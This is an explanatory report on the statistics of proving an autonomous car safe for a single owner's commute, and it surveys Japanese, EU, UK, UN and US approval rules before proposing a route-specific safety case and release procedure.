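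In this calculation, a failure means that the car hit something or needed a person's correction to avoid a likely crash. The mornings when Walter Huang steered back to the right would therefore count as failures.

Let *p* be the chance of a failure on any one trip. The chance of *n* trips in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the highest *p* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time:

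1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), or about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and said it was valid for more than 30 cases.

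After a year of 460 trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/460, or 0.65% per trip. A car that failed on average once every 153 trips, or three times a year, would still have a 5% chance of getting through its first year without a failure. A car that averaged one failure a year would have a 37% chance.

The 0.65% bound is a limit on how bad the car could plausibly be, and it is a poor forecast. Anyone who used it as an estimate would expect three failures next year from a car that has had none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It also notes that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can conflict. Two standard ones give average estimates of 0.22% and 0.11% for our commuter's car, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of assumption.

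The calculation also assumes that every trip has the same chance of failure, independently of the others, and that the car and the road don't change. A real commute breaks all of these assumptions to some degree. The morning and evening trips on one day share the same weather and often the same roadworks. If ice forms on only five days a year, the car has made ten icy trips. The exact upper bound on the chance of failure is then 26% per icy trip, and the other 450 trips do almost nothing to lower it.

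### Sixty thousand years of commuting

Most failures don't kill anyone, so a test for deaths needs far more driving. The same reasoning applies, with miles in place of trips. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate per mile is no higher than a given human rate, a car has to drive −ln(0.05) divided by that rate, in miles, without causing a death.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. At 4,600 miles a year, our commuter would need about 60,000 years to drive that far. Waymo's entire driverless fleet had driven about that distance by June 2026.

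Newer figures change the answer only slightly. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, though first-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates (the rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05). The crash rate below comes from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), which reports 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion miles.

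| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Years of this commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 60,000 |
| Deaths, 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 272 million | 59,000 |
| Deaths, first half of 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 294 million | 64,000 |
| Police-reported crashes, 2024 | 188 | 1.6 million | 350 |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes, 2024 | 332 | 0.9 million | 200 |

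The last two rows differ because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. A car's owner wants to know how often that car will be in a crash, so the last row is the better comparison. That row uses NHTSA's count of 10.9 million vehicles, as reproduced by the National Safety Council, a US safety charity. Counting vehicles instead of crashes would also reduce the 2024 requirement for fatal crashes to about 39,000 years.

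Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. A car with half the human death rate would fail about three times in four, and a car with a tenth of the human rate would still fail about a quarter of the time.

A fairer test would allow some deaths and compare the two rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at the 95% confidence level. That is nearly 2.5 million years of commuting. Even at 50% confidence, which they say carmakers sometimes use for individual components, the test that allows no deaths would take about 14,000 years of commuting.

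These results depend on treating distance as the only evidence. Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher at City, University of London, defended RAND's conclusion on those terms in a mailing-list message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). He also noted that the argument assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same.

### Which human driver to compare with

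Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, asks of any claim to be safer than a human, "Compared to which driver, when, where?" The US average does not describe any one person's commute because it covers all vehicles and times of day. According to NHTSA, motorcyclists made up 16% of the people killed in 2024, and 30% of all deaths involved a driver over the alcohol limit, though few people are drunk at 7:40 on a weekday morning.

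Removing all the alcohol-related deaths would lower the 2024 rate from 1.19 to 0.83 and raise the requirement to 361 million miles, or 78,000 years. This adjustment is only rough, because it still counts the miles drunk drivers cover and because a sober commuter can still be killed by a drunk driver.

The type of road can matter even more. Nationally, vehicles were in about 0.93 police-reported injury crashes per million miles in 2024. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its cities, which excludes freeways, is about 2.6 before correcting for unreported crashes. Our commuter would need about 700 years without an injury crash to show that the car matches the national rate, or about 250 to show that it matches the city rate.

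Using the city benchmark for a quiet suburban route would therefore make the test too easy. A fair benchmark would combine human drivers' rates for each part of the route, at the times of day and in the weather the car will drive in. If people drive the route very safely, the car has to meet a stricter standard and needs even more miles to prove that it does.

Even the national rate varies by source. For the first half of 2026, the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with NHTSA's 1.02. The council's figure is higher partly because it counts deaths up to a year after a crash, while NHTSA stops at 30 days.

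### How many surprises are still to come

A year of commuting is at least enough to estimate how often the car will encounter something new. Alan Turing and his fellow codebreaker I. J. Good devised a method for this during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. It requires only the number of trips on which each kind of event occurred.

Suppose 12 kinds of event, such as a loose horse or a dark traffic signal, each appeared on exactly one of the 460 trips. The Good–Turing estimate of the expected number of new kinds on the next trip is 12/460, or about 0.026, which is one new kind about every 38 trips.

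To see why, suppose a randomly chosen trip among the 460 had come last. Its new events would be those that appeared on no other trip. Across all 460 trips, 12 events appeared on only one trip, so the average is 12/460 new events per trip. If the next trip resembles the earlier ones, we should expect about the same average for it.

Thirty-eight trips is less than a month of work. The estimate is rough, because a count as small as 12 could easily have been higher or lower. Treating it as a random count gives a range of about 22 to 74 trips. The estimate also depends on how events are categorized, since a refuse lorry with workers on the back could count as one kind of event or two. If the recordings stop in September, the estimate doesn't account for snow.

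New events aren't necessarily dangerous, and a car with good general driving skill will handle most of them. But to be as safe as an average driver, it would have to handle nearly all of them. At the national rate, an average driver covering 4,600 miles a year would be in a police-reported crash about once in 65 years. At 12 new kinds of event a year, the car would meet about 785 in that time. If it crashed on one in 100 of them, it would crash about eight times as often as the average driver, even if it never made a mistake in a familiar situation.

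### Why fixing each surprise may not be enough

Whether fixing each problem as it appears works depends on how many different problems there are. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary vehicles that each encounter an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

One vehicle faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring about once every 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. Another vehicle faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. In the same billion miles, engineers see only 1% of them. Fixing all of those improves the vehicle from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

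The second vehicle faces what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that the rarest events together make up a large share of the total. The effect also appears on a single commute. Suppose the car has ten unsafe surprises a year, and its maker permanently fixes each kind the first time it occurs.

| Time since the first drive | Surprises per year if there are 10 kinds, each about once a year | Surprises per year if there are 1,000 kinds, each about once a century |
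|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 year | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| 3 years | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| 10 years | Less than 0.001 | 9.0 |

The first year brings about six unsafe surprises in the first case and about ten in the second. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the total is a poor guide to which column applies. The Good–Turing count, the number of kinds seen exactly once, is a better guide, provided the car also records repeats of events it can now handle. After a year, that count will be about 3.7 in the first case and about 9.9 in the second, matching the yearly rates in the table.

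Nobody knows how heavy the tail is on a real road, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that a shifted power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, describes the random variation in how both people and automated vehicles drive. This offers only indirect support for a heavy tail on the road, because variation in driving behaviour is different from a count of the kinds of object or event there.

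The strongest reply is that a good fix covers more than one kind of surprise. A car that learns to stop for a mattress may also stop for a sofa. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's own summary of the problem, accepts that engineers can use recorded events to imagine whole classes of unusual situations. If each fix covered a hundred related kinds of surprise, the second column of the table would look much more like the first. The argument is strongest against a car that only memorises what it has met, the version of the proposal that depends entirely on the owner's trips.

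### Pooling the trips of 10,000 owners

If 10,000 owners each drive their own commute, they cover 46 million miles a year and reach 275 million in six years. A large carmaker could manage that. If nobody died, the carmaker would have good evidence that its cars were, on average, at least as safe as human drivers.

Each owner would still have only six years of trips on their own route, or 2,760 trips, which gives an upper bound of one failure in 920. The pooled result could also hide a few very bad routes. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 routes are ten times as dangerous as the others, perhaps because they pass a gore like the one at Mountain View. The fleet's average rate would be only 9% higher than if those routes were like the rest, and no realistic amount of driving would be enough to detect the difference in deaths. Koopman calls a lower average toll "only the starting point" in *How Safe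 Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*.

The software is also unlikely to stay the same for six years. If the maker released a new version every two months and wanted 275 million miles of driving on each, it would need about 360,000 owners.

Pooling works better for parts of a route than for whole routes. If each of the 10,000 commutes has nine sets of traffic lights, the cars pass 41 million sets a year. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 14 million. Our commuter passes 4,140 sets a year, so at that rate the car would fail at a traffic light no more than about once in 3,300 years.

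That is a useful result from a single year of data, but it assumes that our commuter's nine junctions are like everyone else's. One of them might have a signal that a tree hides every summer. An engineer would have to check each junction for such differences before applying the fleet's record to it. The owner's recorded trips would be very useful for that check, more than as a count of safe miles.

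### Making rare events common in a test

Accelerated testing is another way around the limit. A simulator makes dangerous behaviour much more common than it is in real traffic, then corrects the result for the difference.

Suppose that on this commute another driver pulls out in front of the car once in every 10,000 approaches to a junction. A simulator makes this happen once in every ten approaches, or 1,000 times as often. After 10,000 simulated approaches, the car has faced 1,000 such drivers and crashed twice. Each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash, because the simulator made it 1,000 times more likely. The estimated rate is 2 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or one crash in five million approaches. If drivers pulled out only as often as they do on the real commute, the car would need about ten million approaches to produce two crashes.

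In a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated drivers to choose the dangerous moves themselves. Because crashes are so rare, a learning program normally gets almost no useful feedback, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

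If that speed-up applied to the RAND figure, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles of testing. The lower figure is about seven months of commuting, though the car would have to drive those miles on a test track or in a simulator. It is very uncertain whether the speed-up would apply, because the simulated danger came from other vehicles. The test wouldn't cover the mattress on the highway or a fault like the outdated target in the Hachioji bus unless somebody included them.

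The correction also requires the true frequency of each dangerous event. If drivers on this route actually pull out once in every 1,000 approaches, the estimate above is ten times too low. Chen and colleagues say that current traffic models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, even after being fitted to real data, mainly because they represent rare behaviour badly.

A single route makes this a little easier, because an engineer can build an accurate copy of ten miles of road and use the owner's recordings to fill it with typical traffic. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026), which belongs to this line of work, uses "risk fields" to give a learning program continuous guidance about danger, so it doesn't have to learn from rare crashes alone. But one owner's recordings can't reliably show how often a once-in-10,000-approaches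 event happens, so those frequencies would have to come from a fleet.

Other simulations search for failures without estimating their rate. Anthony Corso, a researcher in this field, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the longer such a search runs without finding a weakness, "the greater our confidence grows". That is reasonable, but the search gives no rate to compare with a human driver's, and it misses any weakness the simulator can't represent.

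### Using what engineers already know

Before the first trip, a carmaker already has design reviews, simulation results and the record of similar cars. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with the evidence from driving. But an optimistic engineer can choose a prior that almost guarantees a good result.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the car has no more than a tenth of the human death rate". The method then assumes whatever is least favourable to the car about everything the engineer left unstated.

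In a simplified version, let *c* be that prior confidence, *g* the rate the engineers hope they have achieved, *h* the human rate and *m* the number of miles without a death. The least favourable assumption is that a car which misses its target is only just worse than a human driver, since such a car is the hardest to expose by driving it. The confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human is then

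*c* × e^(−*gm*) / [*c* × e^(−*gm*) + (1 − *c*) × e^(−*hm*)]

With *h* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *g* at a tenth of that, reaching 95% confidence takes the following distances:

| Confidence before testing | Miles without a death | Years of this commute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million | 65,000 |
| 75% | 188 million | 41,000 |
| 90% | 76 million | 17,000 |
| 94% | 20 million | 4,300 |

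Prior knowledge greatly reduces the amount of driving needed, but the owner's trips still add almost nothing to the confidence. An engineer who starts at 90% confidence and adds one clean year of this commute ends at 90.0004%. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the earlier work that supports the initial 90%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which develops the method further, shows that naive attempts to be conservative can have the opposite effect. One example is assuming that a car which misses its target has 100 times the human death rate. If a car were that bad, its failures would soon show, so a short clean record would appear to rule it out. In the 90% case, this assumption would cut the requirement from 76 million miles to under 700,000.

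The same paper considers a vehicle that moves to a less demanding environment. Our case is similar if a carmaker tests its system across a whole city and then restricts it to one suburban route. The city miles can count towards the claim, provided the route is easier for the car. An engineer would have to justify that, because a road that is easy for a human driver may not be easy for the car.

### Counting near misses

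Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they supply evidence sooner. If there are 100 near misses for every police-reported crash, the car would need to drive only about 9,000 miles without a near miss to show, with 95% confidence, that its crash rate is no higher than the average driver's. That is two years of commuting instead of 200.

The weak point is the ratio of 100 near misses to 1 crash, which might hold for human drivers but not for a machine. A cautious car may brake early and turn many would-be crashes into near misses, whereas a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may record no near misses before it hits someone. If the true ratio were 10 to 1, the two years would become 20. A maker would need data from many crashes to establish the ratio for its own cars, and the software might change in the meantime.

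Takeovers are a convenient substitute because companies already count them, but Zhao and colleagues argued in a 2020 paper that projecting the trend in takeovers forward isn't a suitable basis for safety claims. They had fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of takeovers during Waymo's public road tests.

Near misses are more useful as warnings. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes an argument in which the company monitors unusual events aggressively and responds to each near miss before something similar causes a loss. This doesn't require a known ratio, but it does need time between the warning and the crash. Koopman and colleagues note that the argument would have to deal with rare events that occur together. In the San Francisco power cut, hundreds of cars met the same unusual conditions on the same afternoon,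 too quickly for lessons from the first car to help the rest.

### After an update or at a new junction

Every method above relies on past evidence, so it matters whether the car or the road has changed. A software update can introduce a new fault, as Waymo's did with school buses, even if the car behaves as before on most of the route. The 460 earlier trips can't rule out such a fault, because the car drove them with the old software.

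Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that an update introduced a fault that causes a failure once in 20 trips. They would need 47 clean trips, or about five weeks, to reduce that chance to 1%. If the fault caused a failure only once in 200 trips, they would need 479 clean trips, or just over a year. The maker would probably have released several more updates by then.

Discarding all the old evidence would be too strict if, for example, the maker could show that an update changed only the map display. Researchers are studying how much old evidence can count in less clear cases. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work on using a vehicle's safe operation before an improvement to argue that it is safe afterward, and on drawing conclusions from tests that may not be independent. Any such argument needs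 some reason beyond the old trips to believe that the update didn't make the car worse.

A change to the road usually affects less of the evidence. If the council replaces one of the nine sets of traffic lights with a roundabout, the 460 trips through each of the other eight still count, but the car has no record of the roundabout. Traffic may also queue in new places, which would make the record for the neighbouring junctions a little less reliable. If the owner drove the route manually for a month, the car would have 40 recordings of the roundabout. Even if it then drove itself through 40 times without a mistake, the upper bound on its failure rate there would be about 7%.

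## What must be shown before a vehicle drives a named route unattended

Regulators cannot wait through 60,000 years of commuting for proof, so the rules for unattended vehicles rely mostly on tests, an argument about the design, and limits on where the vehicle may go. Several countries already approve unattended driving in specific places. None appears to have approved a private car for its owner's route, although some of the rules come close to describing one.

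### Japan: approve the vehicle, then the route

Japan approves the vehicle and its use on a route separately. The transport ministry checks the vehicle against safety standards under the Road Transport Vehicle Act (City-Yuwa, *Autonomous Vehicles An Overview of the Current Situation in Japan*, 2025). An operator then applies to the prefecture's public safety commission for a "specified automated operation" permit.

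The application must include a plan, which according to Legal 500 lists the vehicles, route, dates, people involved and monitoring arrangements. METI's *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023) outlines the first approved plan, for the carts at Eiheiji. The applicant was the company that runs the service, not the manufacturer.

In Japan, the operator must place a supervisor either in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring station, according to SIP-adus, a government research programme. After an accident, the supervisor must alert the nearest fire department immediately and send someone to the scene. An operator who handles an accident badly or breaks traffic law can lose the permit, according to IoT World Today's *Japan to Greenlight Self-Driving Vehicles in 2023* (2022).

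The commuter could fill in most of such a plan, since the route and timetable hardly change. The commuter might also qualify as the supervisor in the vehicle, but would then have to stay awake during the drive.

### The EU, Germany and Slovakia

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers automated driving within predefined areas, "hub-to-hub" trips on a predefined route with fixed start and end points, and automated valet parking. It applies to passenger cars, including "dual mode" cars that a person can also drive. These cars may switch between manual and automated driving only while stopped. A car that drives itself between a house and an office seems to fit the hub-to-hub description.

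To get approval, the manufacturer has to show that the system creates no more risk than a human-driven vehicle, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. It supplies design documents, a hazard analysis, test results and a certificate for its safety management system, which is the set of processes it uses to find and fix problems. The authority then tests the vehicle on a track and on real roads, and introduces faults to see how the vehicle reacts. Simulation can supplement the required physical tests but not replace them.

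The regulation gives an indicative overall target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Our commute averages 30 mph when the trip takes 20 minutes, and at that speed the target equals one death per 300 million miles, less than a third of the US rate for 2025.

The regulation doesn't require anyone to watch the car continuously. If the manufacturer's design includes an operator, on board or remote, that person may request a stop or confirm a proposed manoeuvre while the car is stationary, but may not drive. After a crash, the car must try to reach a safe stop, and it may resume only once its own checks or an operator confirm it is safe. The manufacturer must report safety-relevant incidents to the authorities.

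The software rules require the manufacturer to document how any continuously learning algorithm processes data and to identify the software version that the approval covers. Updating a stored record of the road every day might be acceptable under these rules. Retraining the driving network every night on the owner's trips would be much harder to justify, because each car would soon be running software that no authority had examined.

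EU countries still decide where these vehicles may operate, and they don't have to designate any routes. Special approvals for fully automated vehicles are also limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift that limit, but only for valet parking at up to 30 km/h, so automation is reaching car parks before commutes, as with Continental's Trained Parking. The regulation took effect on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

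Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving comes closer to providing for approval of a particular commute. The manufacturer obtains an operating permit for the vehicle from the federal motor authority, based on technical documents and tests. The vehicle's keeper then asks the responsible state authority to approve an operating area. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off or authorise a manoeuvre remotely, but doesn't have to watch each vehicle constantly. The federal authority can demand the vehicle's data and withdraw the permit if the vehicle proves unsafe. A private keeper could in principle apply for an area containing one commute, but would need a vehicle with the federal permit and someone to supervise it.

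Slovakia's rules apply from 1 December 2026. Refresher's *Taxík bez šoféra už čoskoro aj na slovenských cestách* says an operator must test the vehicle, obtain a transport ministry licence and keep to approved sections of road. A trained supervisor in a control centre may watch several cars but drive only one at a time. A recorder must save the 30 seconds before a safety event and the 10 seconds after it, and the operator must keep the recording for two years. No car had received a licence at the time of that report.

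### Britain, the United Nations and the United States

Britain has passed its law but has not yet brought all of it into force. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a company will apply for authorisation and take legal responsibility for how the car drives. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes a "self-driving test", which a car essentially passes if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling or monitoring it. The authorisation will also specify where and in what circumstances it may do so. Some cars will need a "user-in-charge", a person aboard who can take over when the car signals. For the rest, a licensed operator will have to oversee the trip. The Act also provides for investigations of incidents.

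The government's consultation on the detailed rules closed on 5 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*), and the *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* aims to implement the Act in 2027. Permits for passenger services came earlier, on 15 May 2026, but they suit a taxi company rather than a person driving to work (Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). From 7 January 2027, Britain will restrict companies from marketing driver assistance as self-driving (Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*).

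The UN regulation covers the vehicle rather than its route. UN delegates voted for it in June 2026, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object within six months of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News (2026) had reported an earlier date, about a month after the vote. Once the regulation is in force, CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports, a vehicle from one participating country can go on sale in the others without further checks.

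The manufacturer must show that the car drives at least as well as a competent human. Countries outside the main agreement, such as the United States and China, are covered by a parallel set of rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the requirements as a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring and reporting after release. The University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) quotes Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in safe autonomy, as calling the approach "use-case agnostic". The approach doesn't determine whether a car may drive past a particular school.

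The United States has no national scheme for approving such cars. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Autonomous Vehicles In The US* (2026) reports that the latest federal bill has not advanced since February. New York requires a licensed driver behind the wheel, while Texas, Arizona and Florida allow driverless testing.

California requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply for commercial deployment. According to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, the state's new rules require manufacturers to have communication links that let them respond to first responders within 30 seconds. In an emergency, officials can order an area cleared, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule, and the state can restrict where or how its cars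 operate.

| Rules | Position in late 2026 | Main obstacle for our commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | In force, with services running | Needs a Level 4 vehicle and a supervisor |
| EU | In force, with a cap on vehicle numbers except for valet parking | The manufacturer must apply, and the country must allow the route |
| Germany | In force | Needs a vehicle with a federal permit and a technical supervisor |
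| Britain | Main scheme due in 2027 | Cannot yet get a car authorised |
| UN | Expected in January 2027 | Covers the vehicle, not permission to use a route |
| United States | Different rules in each state | No suitable car on sale, and some states require a driver |

### Can any private car do this today?

No private car appears to be allowed to drive its owner unattended from door to door on public roads anywhere. Level 3 cars, the first of which Japan approved in 2021, come closest, but the driver must be ready to take over, and so cannot sleep at the wheel or send the car out empty.

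Automated valet parking is the main case in which a privately owned car doesn't need a driver, but it covers parking areas, not the roads between them. Waymo's driverless taxis aren't in this category because the company owns them.

Tesla says it may let customers' cars drive without supervision in the second quarter of 2027. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, owners would add their cars to a network that Tesla manages, and the cars could drive unsupervised only within its Robotaxi zones. Cars with a certain older computer would not qualify. Someone whose home and office lie in the same zone might then be able to ride to work unattended. Tesla's current zones mostly avoid highways, though, so our commuter's four highway miles would probably be excluded. Tesla would also decide where the car could go, regardless of how often the owner had driven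 the route.

### A safety case for one dark junction

Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with setting a single performance figure that every vehicle must meet. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address but doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a driving exam. The developer must state its claims, explain why the evidence supports them, and look for reasons the claims might be wrong.

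ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera facing the low sun may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken camera cable. Developers following ISO 21448 work to reduce the risk from hazardous situations they know about and search for ones they don't. The safety argument should cover power cuts from the start, because developers already know that traffic lights can fail.

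Suppose the maker of our commuter's car claims that "the car will not enter the junction when the signals are dark". This is stricter than Waymo's design, which treats such a junction as a four-way stop. The main claim depends on several smaller ones:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car knows that this junction has signals | A survey, the owner's drives and measured position errors | Temporary signals, or a position error that matches the car to the wrong junction |
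| It does not mistake a dark signal for a green one | Track tests with the power off, and images taken in low sun | Sunlight makes a lens look lit, or the network copies other cars that keep moving |
| It detects the problem early enough to stop | Measured detection distances and braking tests on wet and dry roads | A lorry hides the signal, or the power fails just before the line |
| Nothing overrides the decision to stop | Tests with software faults and deliberately wrong remote instructions | An update changes the priorities, or a remote worker wrongly says "go" |
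| It can wait without creating another danger | A checked stopping place and a recovery plan | Traffic approaches too fast, or other stopped cars fill the space |

The owner's recordings help mostly with the first claim. If the lights worked on every trip, the recordings are almost useless for the second and could be misleading, because the network might have learned to go when neighbouring cars go, much as ALVINN learned to steer by a ditch. The tests therefore have to include a traffic light that is out while other drivers continue through the junction.

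The third claim is too strong as originally worded. At 40 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 49 metres to stop. If the signals fail when it is 20 metres from the line, it will enter the junction unless it brakes much harder, which could cause a rear-end crash. The maker should limit the claim to signals that are already dark when the car still has room to stop, and add a separate claim for signals that fail after that point. A sudden blackout alone shouldn't make the car stop in the middle of the junction.

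Targeted tests can support the revised claim much faster than commuting can. If the car stops correctly in all 300 representative tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. At that bound, a car that meets dark signals twice a year would wrongly enter a junction about once in 50 years. However, 300 tests at noon would provide very little evidence of how the car performs in the low sun at 7:40 a.m.

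After release, a wrong entry should count against the claim even if no other vehicle was nearby. The maker needs to investigate it as a failure of the argument rather than wait for a crash.

### A release procedure for one commute

No regulator appears to have published a procedure for approving a car to drive one person's commute. The six steps below combine the rules and standards above with lessons from the failures at places such as Mountain View, Hachioji and Austin. They assume the "jumpstart" version of the proposal and a car with redundant brakes, steering and computers.

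1. List the conditions for each segment. One set of conditions for the whole ten miles would hide the differences between its parts. The maker also has to identify where the car can stop:

| Segment | Conditions | Where to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Residential street | No ice, and no bin collections until the maker has tested them | At the kerb, clear of driveways |
| Primary school | 20 mph at most, and lower when parked cars hide the pavement | Beyond the crossing |
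| Nine sets of lights | All signals working and visible | A checked place before each junction |
| Railway bridge | No water in the dip and no flood warning | Before the slope, with room to turn around |
| Highway | Clear visibility and no roadworks the maker has not assessed | A hard shoulder or the next exit |
| Office car park | Gate open and a space available | A reserved bay |

The car needs a stricter limit near the school than the EU minimum, which requires it to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. A car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) could meet that requirement and still hit a child at about 28 km/h. At 20 mph (32 km/h), the impact speed would be about 12 km/h, so driving slowly past parked cars matters more than learning the exact shape of the road.

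2. Run the software silently beside the driver. The owner drives for several months while the software plans what it would do, without controlling the car. Engineers examine places where the two differ, such as a stop the software would have missed. They should also review some cases where they agree, because the owner may have made the same mistake. As with ALVINN's lessons, this step can't show how the software recovers from its own errors.

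3. Test rare events in simulation and on a track. The maker tests dark signals, a child hidden by a van, a lorry moving backwards and a flooded dip. It also deliberately delays or corrupts the software's data, to look for faults like the one in the Hachioji bus. Simulation can vary each event thousands of times, but track tests have to confirm that the simulated sensors and brakes behave like the real ones.

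4. Drive supervised and count takeovers. The route-specific software now controls the car, with an attentive person ready to intervene. A camera checks where that person is looking, and the car logs near misses that nobody corrected. The maker should use trained drivers for at least some trips, because an owner who has seen 200 smooth commutes may no longer be watching. The rule suggested by Mountain View applies to each segment: if anyone has to prevent a likely crash, the segment fails until engineers have fixed the cause and repeated the tests.

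5. Prove safe stopping everywhere on the route. A stationary car has not necessarily reached a minimal risk condition, because under the EU regulation the stop must also reduce the risk of a crash. A car in a live highway lane may not meet that test. The EU regulation requires the car to stop in the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. From 60 mph, that takes about 90 metres and nearly seven seconds.

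Checking a stopping place every 100 metres means checking about 160 in each direction. The maker can assess many of them in simulation, then test the hardest ones with real faults. If the highway has no shoulder for a mile, the car must be able to travel that mile after losing a camera or its main computer, or it shouldn't use that stretch unattended. The maker also needs a plan for collecting a stopped car, since the EU regulation lets it resume driving only after checks confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

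6. Allow unattended trips, with rules for withdrawing permission. The first trips should take place in dry weather and daylight, with remote staff available. Before each one, the car confirms its software version, checks the forecast and road closures, and obtains a fresh authorisation from the maker. During the trip, it compares the road with its stored record. A new skip may need only a wider path, but a new lane layout should close the segment until somebody has assessed it.

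After a collision, a wrong entry into a junction or an unexplained near miss, unattended driving on the affected segment should be suspended for every car running the same software. If the cause could recur elsewhere, the suspension has to cover those places too. After an update, the car returns to step 3 and, unless the update's effects are clearly limited, to supervised driving. The EU regulation already requires a car to record its position and software version with every safety event, which would help connect incidents that Walter Huang's data did not allow to be connected.

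### Would the cost be worth it?

Many carmakers would first object to the cost. If the route-specific work took 200 hours at $100 an hour, one commute would cost $20,000, and few people would pay that much to avoid driving ten miles. BMW planned to charge nearly $6,000 in Germany for a Level 3 option on its flagship saloon, but cancelled it in March 2026 because demand was too low to make it profitable, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

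The best way to lower the cost for each owner is to approve segments rather than whole commutes, since many people use the same highway and pass the same school. If 100 owners shared the cost of an average segment, each owner's bill would fall to about $200, plus the continuing cost of maintenance and remote staff. This would work much better for someone in a dense suburb than for someone at the end of a rural lane.

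It would also turn the personal commute into something like a robotaxi service area, made up of roads the maker has approved one at a time. That would probably be a better product than a car that can only drive to one office, because it could take another approved road when the usual one floods.

### Who answers for the car?

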